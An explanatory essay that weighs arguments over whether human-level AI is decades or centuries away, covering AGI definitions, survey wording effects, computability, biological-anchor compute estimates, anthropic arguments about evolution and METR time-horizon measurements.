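# Is human-level AI decades or centuries away? The arguments for decades, the claim that human thought has a missing ingredient, and how to judge between them

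## Fixing what is being predicted and what "secret sauce" means

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would be a machine that could do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. Many AI researchers expect such machines within decades. Others think human-level AI is centuries away or impossible, because they believe human thought has a "secret sauce" that computers cannot have or that nobody has yet found.

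A more common name for the technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and could replace a person almost anywhere. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's use, coined it again in 2001 for a book that emphasized self-understanding and learning to solve unfamiliar problems. The term has gained more meanings since.

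Because of this looseness, two people can agree on every fact about present systems and still give dates decades apart, if one means a machine that passes exams and the other means one that can run a hospital. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that AGI is already here because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compared the claim with five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on ladders of capability, psychological test batteries or how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts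 deserve limited weight, but readers can easily confirm from the definitions that the same system can meet one and fail another.

Without a shared definition, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is about machines and how much is about terminology. A shared definition would not settle the disagreement, though. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing.

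### Definitions of human-level AI

The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how much is "most". A machine that did all office work but no plumbing might or might not meet the definition, depending on how the work is counted. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter's wording to 2018 and describes a newer statement of principles that puts less emphasis on AGI.

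*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a person. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on ability tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10%, and only a score of 100% is AGI. Physical skills and the kind of specialist know-how that employers pay for do not count. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have followed, so the pattern of scores across domains is more interesting than the totals. A system that lacks a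 single ability is not AGI under this definition, however well it does elsewhere, but it might already do a good deal of paid work. The economic and psychological definitions can therefore give different dates, and it is not obvious which would come first.

"Human-level" also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar test of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. They compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In ordinary usage, a system could be called human-level if it beat the median person in all ten faculties or if it reached the 99th percentile in all ten. Some forecasters set a higher standard and require a machine to equal the best professionals in virtually every cognitive field.

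The research group AI Impacts uses a broader target in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition includes physical work and adds a condition about cost that has nothing to do with thought.

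From here on, "human-level AI" means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable person. This target suits a dispute about what human thought contains better than HLMI does, because it leaves out surgery and plumbing, which depend on robot hands as well as on thinking, and has no cost requirement. Any machine that met the HLMI standard would also meet this one, so human-level AI would arrive no later than HLMI.

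### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with a precise definition, a forecast date could refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three. Capability arrives when a system can first do what the definition requires, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in widely used products and workflows. Social change begins when the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Some forecasters include social change in their definition, using "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

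The gaps between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The lag for AI could be quite different, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch) and very capable systems might speed up their own adoption. However long the lag is, these are separate events, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right.

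The secret-sauce dispute concerns only the first event. Regulation, cost and employers' caution are good reasons to expect late deployment, but they aren't evidence that human thought has an ingredient machines lack, so slow adoption doesn't support the secret-sauce argument for "centuries".

### How the wording of a question moves the answer

In late 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about HLMI and "full automation of labour", two targets that look almost identical. Full automation is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both were about capability. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

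A gap of 69 years is very hard to reconcile with the definitions. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they list several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other question followed a series about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and working through concrete cases may have made respondents more cautious. Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have read adoption into the question despite the instruction not to, an easy mistake that Sarma and colleagues also make when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

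Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to name the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half to give a probability for a given year. The first format gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34 years. They do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

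The gap between tasks and occupations also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and it was still 56 years in the answers from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). One response is to treat the two questions as noisy measurements of the same opinion, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does. Pooling them gives a median of 2073. The same analysis notes that the earlier, task-based date has had far more publicity. Readers who have seen only that date know the more optimistic half of the evidence, and should allow for an error of decades from the wording alone.

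### What a computer can and cannot do

Some versions of the secret-sauce claim are about present machines and others are about all possible computers, and telling them apart takes a little theory. A program is a finite list of instructions, each simple enough for a machine to carry out mechanically. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine for following such lists. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A Turing machine would be very slow in practice, but with enough time and tape it can compute anything that a laptop or a data centre can, including the neural networks of current AI, which are very long programs of simple arithmetic.

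A problem is non-computable when no program can solve every case of it, however much time and memory the program has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H always got this right. A second program, D, could then take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong in this case and a program that is always right cannot exist.

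No single program can correctly decide whether every program halts, but programs can decide a great many individual cases. A program can also give the right answers for any finite list of cases, because it could contain those answers. A person who got a thousand halting questions right would therefore have done nothing that a program could not match. A claim that people have a non-computable power has to be about an unlimited ability. Nobody lives long enough to display such an ability in full, so the evidence for it must come from something other than a record of what people have done.

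The physical Church-Turing thesis connects these facts about programs to brains. It is the conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The original Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is much weaker. It is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. No proof from axioms could establish the physical thesis, just as none could establish that nothing travels faster than light. The evidence for it is that the laws physicists rely on take the form of equations that computers can approximate. This includes quantum physics as it stands. A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of quantum events, though sometimes enormously slowly, and a quantum computer would solve certain problems faster but could not solve any non-computable ones. A physical process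 that solved the halting problem would refute the physical thesis, but nobody has found one.

If the thesis is true and the brain is a physical system like any other, some program could reproduce what a brain does. But the thesis gives no guidance on finding that program and no limit on how long it would take to run.

### Three meanings of "secret sauce"

A non-computable ingredient is a process in human thought that no program could reproduce, however long it ran. Anyone who believes in one has to reject the physical Church-Turing thesis or hold that thought is not wholly physical. If people need the ingredient for cognitive tasks, computers will never reach human level; if they can do their jobs without it, it doesn't affect the forecast. Even if computers can never reach human level, engineers might one day build a different kind of device that uses the same physics as the ingredient,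 provided the ingredient is physical.

An infeasible ingredient is one that a program could supply in principle, but nobody could find or run that program with realistic resources. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end, but no computer will ever finish the calculation. Strong chess programs use other methods, so the infeasibility of one route does not show that every route is infeasible. On this view, human-level AI stays out of reach for as long as the required resources do. The claim is testable only if it puts a number on those resources, because hardware and methods improve, and what was unrealistic in 1990 may be feasible now.

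An undiscovered ingredient is a process that ordinary computers could run today or soon if researchers knew what it was. It delays human-level AI by as long as the discovery takes, which might be two years or a hundred. A weakness in a current system can support the claim that an ingredient is undiscovered, but not the stronger claim that computers can't have it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, which showed that its designers had not supplied this ability but gave no reason to think that a program could not supply it. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating observations about current systems as conclusions about all computers.

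Writers on AI safety use the same phrase in yet another way. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki entry on their debates, describes the view that general intelligence has a simple core, and that a small number of large insights separate present systems from it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this view. Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small gains. The opposing argument is that humans came to far outstrip chimpanzees in science in a short time by evolutionary standards, which suggests that some final piece made a great difference.

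For sceptics, "secret sauce" is a reason to expect a long wait, whereas in the wiki entry it is a reason to think that AI could arrive suddenly, soon after someone finds the last insight. The two uses are compatible, because an undiscovered ingredient could delay AI for decades and then bring rapid change. But AI might not follow the insight quickly. Researchers might have the insight years before they can afford the hardware to run it, and they might already have it without knowing. Sceptics seldom consider another point in the entry, that evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so an automated search, such as the training of a neural network, might find it too, without any researcher understanding what had been missing.

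### Performance and consciousness

Many people who doubt that machines will reach human level are really doubting that machines will ever feel or understand anything. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson separates the question of whether AI will match people at all tasks, which observation can settle, from the question of whether it will truly think or only appear to. He treats the two as "logically distinct", so a person can answer yes to either and no to the other. When a commenter told him that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation, meaning that AI could have the same effects whether or not it truly understands.

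The definitions above are all about performance. Burnell and colleagues state explicitly that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. A machine that could do all human cognitive work would count as human-level AI on the day it appeared, even if it had no conscious experience. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore need not change the predicted date.

Consciousness would affect the timing of human-level AI if some tasks required it. Someone might argue that certain tasks require conscious understanding, as the physicist Roger Penrose does for mathematics, and that a machine without it would fail at them. This is a legitimate argument about timing, but it is now a claim about a missing ability. Anyone making it needs to explain which tasks the machine would fail and whether the missing ingredient is non-computable, infeasible or only undiscovered.

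Most methods of forecasting human-level AI assume that ordinary computers can achieve it and that researchers will find out how. The first step is to see what dates these methods give under those assumptions. The next is to test the assumptions against each kind of missing ingredient, and the last is to combine the results. For example, someone who sees a 20% chance that cognitive work needs a non-computable ingredient must take the probability calculated for each date under the assumption that computers can do the work and multiply it by 0.8. The
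 resulting probability that computers reach human level can't exceed 80% for any date.

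## Estimating the computation needed from the brain and from evolution

The oldest way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive starts from the human brain, the one thing known to have human-level ability. A brain is finite, so it performs a finite amount of computation, which researchers can estimate from what they know about nerve cells. Computing power gets cheaper over time, so they can then estimate when somebody will be able to afford a machine that does as much.

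Anyone who believes human thought has a non-computable ingredient will reject this argument at the outset. Others can object that the estimate of the brain's computation may be wrong, or that a machine with enough computing power may still lack the program that would make it intelligent.

### Counting the brain's operations

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nerve cells signal to each other across junctions called synapses. The simplest estimate of the brain's computation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each one handles per second and by the number of FLOP a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one signal.

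Joseph Carlsmith worked through this method and several others in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each handles roughly 0.1 to 2 signals per second. If reproducing one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total ranges from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second to 10¹⁵ × 2 × 100, or about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

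Most of the spread comes from the last of the three quantities. Nobody knows how much of the chemistry inside a nerve cell matters to thought and how much only keeps the cell alive, or therefore how much a computer would have to imitate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier found a way round this problem. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers understood its work (detecting edges and movement) well enough to write programs that did the same. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

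Moravec's forecasts also show how this kind of estimate can fail. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used a lower figure, 10¹³ operations per second, to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed early in the 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. Today a single high-end AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the hardware needed to run a mind is no longer the main expense.

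### From running a mind to training one

An adult brain has had decades to learn, and a machine would have to learn too. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to train such a machine. She worked for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety research. The foundation had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her forecast was for transformative AI (TAI), which she pictured as raising the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. A system might do that while still lacking some human abilities, so her dates apply only roughly to human-level AI.

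The simplest calculation treats a human life as a training run. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach their most productive age, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate like this, based on a brain, a lifetime or evolution, is called a biological anchor. Cotra weighted six of them because she did not know which comparison was right. Her figures are for a machine trained with 2020 methods.

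| Anchor | What training is assumed to resemble | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷ (10²⁴ before an allowance for inefficiency) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A search over designs as compact as the human genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
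| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | roughly midway between the short and long figures | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Something that takes more than evolution did | not estimated | 10% |

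The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Each is the product of three numbers: the FLOP the network performs per second of experience, the length of experience in one training example, and the number of examples. Cotra set the first at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she assumed that human designs are somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. She estimated the number of examples from existing networks, which need more data as they get larger. A brain-scale network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the values adjusted during training, and the number of examples would grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

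The length of an example, or "horizon", was her largest uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This is clear at once for a program that predicts the next word in a text, but might take a year for one that runs a company. A year contains about half a million minutes, so moving from one-minute to one-year examples multiplies the computation needed for training by about half a million.

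The genome anchor assumes that researchers could search as efficiently as evolution did. Evolution adjusted genomes rather than individual synapses, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design a system this compact. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, training a system to learn new video games as well as a person does should have cost only a couple of million dollars, but nobody had trained one.

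To estimate the computation done over the course of evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the total computation animals typically performed each second. Most of those animals were tiny, so she treated the average animal as a nematode worm performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed 10²¹ animals were alive at any time. That comes to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

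Cotra left a 10% probability that none of the anchors would suffice, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. The secret sauce falls mostly within this 10%. An infeasible ingredient could push the requirement above evolution's total, and with a non-computable one, no amount of computation would be enough. Readers who take these possibilities more seriously than she did can raise the 10% and scale down the other probabilities. Raising it to 40%, for example, lowers the probability of arrival by any date this century by a third.

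### Turning computation into a date

To get from FLOP to a year, Cotra also had to forecast how fast hardware would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and how much somebody would pay for a single training run. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on these forecasts. Her best guesses were that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of American GDP. The resulting median was close to 2050.

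A simplified calculation shows where that date comes from. The largest training runs of 2020 used around 10²³ FLOP. A target of 10³⁴ FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's range, is 10¹¹ times larger. Her long-run growth rates for hardware, algorithms and spending multiply to about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the target would take 28 years, from 2020 to 2048.

Reality moved much faster. Alexander went back to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had used Epoch's data to check a successor to Cotra's model built by Tom Davidson. "Effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, had grown 10.7-fold a year. In the simplified sum, that rate closes the gap in under eleven years and brings the date forward to about 2031. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.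 (Alexander puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year, which looks too high. With that rate the simplified sum would give 2040, ten years before her median.)

Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is 200%. Her main evidence was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody can optimise directly for something that does not exist yet. Alexander thinks AlexNet was a misleading case, because matching it had become easy and few savings were left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had plenty. Cotra had warned that she had studied this part of the model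 least.

Alexander thinks the episode supports the method, since correcting one or two numbers produces a date that many people now find plausible. This support is weaker than it sounds, because Crox made the correction with data from after 2020, and the corrected date agrees with other people's current forecasts, not with an observed arrival of human-level AI. People can measure growth in computation, but the target of 10³⁴ was a guess in 2020 and still is. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models of this type are now in the 2030s, and they want independent teams to challenge the core assumptions, as happens in climate modelling.

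In 2022, before the retrospectives, Cotra moved her own median estimate to 2040, partly because she now had a lower threshold in mind, AI that speeds up AI research.

Some forecasters accept inputs like these and still reject the dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put predictions about computing from a forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. The predictions came from superforecasters, people with unusually good records, and the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly for this probability, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. The superforecasters must have rejected the anchors or expected obstacles that computation does not remove, because the model already used their own expectations about chip prices and budgets.

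### What happened when machines passed a lifetime's computation

Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP some time ago. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes of computation, and that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 lifetimes. Grok 4 also exceeds the 10²⁶ FLOP that a lifetime would require at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. By general agreement, neither system was human-level AI.

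So a lifetime's computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP, is not enough to produce a human-level mind, even with a competent learning method. Cotra had not expected it to be, and gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. She centred it at 10²⁷ FLOP because machines already needed far more experience than people and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, some company would have trained such a system already.

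The raw totals understate progress on Cotra's scale, which assumes the methods of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a FLOP after five years was worth about 240 FLOP in 2020, and Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP on her scale. That is well above even her adjusted lifetime figure, but only about a hundredth of the short-horizon estimate, the next anchor up. The failure of the lifetime anchor is therefore little evidence about the others.

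Two systems can also use the same total computation in very different ways. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Cotra estimates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read that much. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹² for each second a person would spend reading the same text, some 300 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. GPT-3 was much smaller than a brain but trained on much more text than any person could read. Its shortcomings are therefore poor evidence about what a brain-sized system would learn from a single lifetime of experience.

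Still, people get more out of a given amount of computation than these systems did. Either an undiscovered ingredient, such as a better way of learning, or a head start inherited from evolution would explain this. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the total amount of computation alone, and neither requires anything a computer couldn't do.

### Whether machines must compute as brains do

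Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the method altogether. He argues that how much computation intelligence takes depends on how well its builders understand it, so a machine needn't require the same amount as a brain. Builders who understood intelligence well could manage with less, while others might fail even with far more. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do a great many things at once, while a chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast machine that takes one step at a time can imitate a slow one that takes many at once, but the reverse isn't generally possible. Some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation might therefore take a chip very little.

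This seems to make the date more uncertain in both directions, but Yudkowsky used it to argue for an earlier one. He reasoned that many people were looking for better methods, and that if the existing ones were not going to succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a replacement first. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late but so far has not been right about the reason, because the existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. The closest thing to a new method is the reasoning model, which since 2024 has let systems use extra computation while they work on an answer, but Alexander considers that too small a change to count. Others could reasonably disagree, since Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training.

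In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, supposes, without fully believing it, that the key to human intelligence is a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks. People could understand this algorithm but have not yet found it, so it is an undiscovered ingredient in the previous section's sense. That would explain why machines passed 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching human level, since their builders did not have the algorithm.

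Byrnes then argues that a lifetime's computation would be more than enough once someone found the algorithm. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand to allow for inefficient machines. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate a brain. The computation actually needed should be even lower, because programmers who know what a circuit is for don't have to simulate its cells. For example, a brain might use thirty neurons wired in a loop to produce a steady rhythm, which a program can produce with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. Byrnes sees a better than one in four chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years of the algorithm's discovery, and gives similar odds that training it would cost less than $10 million.

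If he is right, human-level AI would come soon after the idea, because data centres would already have the hardware. But we can't tell from the argument when the idea will arrive, which is what the sceptics and the forecasters disagree about. The argument also depends on evolution having given babies little besides the algorithm. If it also gave them a good deal of specific knowledge, a machine would have to acquire that knowledge somehow, and one lifetime of experience might not be enough.

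In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the anchors but still defends them. He values them as limits on the date of human-level AI, so it does not matter much to him whether engineers will really copy a brain or re-run evolution. If training on some enormous scale would work, human-level AI should arrive no later than the day somebody can afford that training, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner.

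That is a good reply to Yudkowsky, because his point about efficient design rules out the anchors as lower limits but not as upper limits. An upper limit is useful, however, only if the computation becomes affordable and is sufficient. Cotra put evolution's total almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably pay for in 2020. Her figure also covers only nervous systems, and anyone who re-ran evolution would need to simulate bodies and surroundings too, in enough detail for intelligence to be an advantage. The neural-network anchors become affordable much sooner, but they are upper limits only for someone who already believes that large enough networks, trained roughly as they are now, would reach human level.

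### What evolution's success shows

Evolution produced the human brain by blind search, which is one reason to think a large enough search by machine would succeed too. Moravec and others have argued that engineers should be able to do what evolution did, because they can plan and borrow each other's designs.

Cotra gives some reasons to expect engineers to need less computation than evolution did. The number of animals alive at any time depended on how many the environment could feed, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because predators kill clever animals too, whereas researchers can set tests that measure the abilities they want. Results so far support this expectation. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play the video game StarCraft II at a very high level with about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra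 estimates that the animal kingdom performed more computation than that in every second of its history.

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out a gap in the evolutionary argument. A planet has inhabitants who can study its history only if intelligence evolved there. Suppose the universe contains 10²² planets like the early Earth. Intelligence would evolve on 10²¹ of them if the odds were one in ten, and on ten million if the odds were one in 10¹⁵. In both cases, all the intelligent inhabitants would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet. So the fact that it did so on Earth does not show that it was likely to.

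This could make the evolution anchor far too low. The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is the computation needed on a planet where evolution produced human intelligence. If evolution does so on only one planet in 10¹⁵, anyone repeating it from scratch should expect to need 10¹⁵ attempts, or about 10⁵⁶ FLOP. Human intelligence would then have an ingredient that is infeasible to find by blind search.

How much of the evolutionary argument holds depends partly on what people may infer from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, this favours "one in ten" over "one in 10¹⁵" by a factor of 10¹⁴, which removes the problem. Many philosophers distrust this rule because it makes them almost certain that the universe contains many observers before they have looked at it. Under the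 main rival, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as though they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. On that rule, having evolved is no evidence that evolving was easy.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that observers would not be guaranteed to find. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but intelligence need not have evolved in other lines on their planet. Octopuses can also learn and solve problems, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had very little brain. So these abilities must have evolved separately in the two lines, which would be unlikely if they were nearly impossible to evolve.

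The timing of evolution also gives a clue about how unlikely intelligence was. If intelligence requires a series of very unlikely steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable, then on the few planets where they all happen, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the time available. On Earth, only about 600 million of the planet's 4.5 billion years separate the first nervous systems from human beings, so probably very few such steps happened in between.

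Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection can be answered fully or in part, depending on which rule of reasoning is correct. A sceptic can still argue that the last step to human intelligence may have been unlikely. Octopuses and crows are evidence that animal cleverness evolves fairly easily, but only one lineage is known to have gone on to develop mathematics and science, and we could not be asking the question if none had. Progress in AI avoids this problem because our existence did not guarantee it. Neural networks learned to recognise objects and write fluent prose with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

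## Extrapolating measured progress

Cotra's method requires a guess about how much computation a human-level mind takes. Researchers can also estimate a date without that guess by measuring what AI systems can do, fitting a trend to the measurements, and extending it to a level they consider human. This estimate is reliable only if the trend lasts and the measurements cover everything human-level work demands.

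The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering. Picking out the shell script from four file names, one of the easiest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

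The researchers then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Next, each AI system attempted each task about eight times. Success became rarer as the tasks got longer, so the researchers fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each system's results:

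p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the system's chance of success, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The system's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, because the two logarithms cancel when t equals h. A system with a one-hour horizon and a curve of typical steepness has about an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one.

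Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubled at roughly regular intervals, about every seven months (207 days). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

A time horizon measures how much connected human work a task contains. It is sometimes mistaken for how long a system can work alone, a misunderstanding that one of the method's main developers tried to correct in a note published by METR (2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running results, reports that systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean two hours of work by the system. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because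 a thousand people could divide them up.

### The readings so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. The first four rows of the table come from that release and the last two from later measurements. Anthropic makes the Claude systems.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
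| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | very wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too wide to measure |

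In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Few of the tasks are longer than that, so the results for a system that solves nearly all of them would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 100.

METR has since added longer tasks and published the new results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which repeats them from the news site The Information, so they are best treated as approximate.

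The doubling time depends on the start date. In the January data it was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks used. For the period since 2024, the older set of tasks gave 109 days instead of 89. A short period contains few systems, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven.

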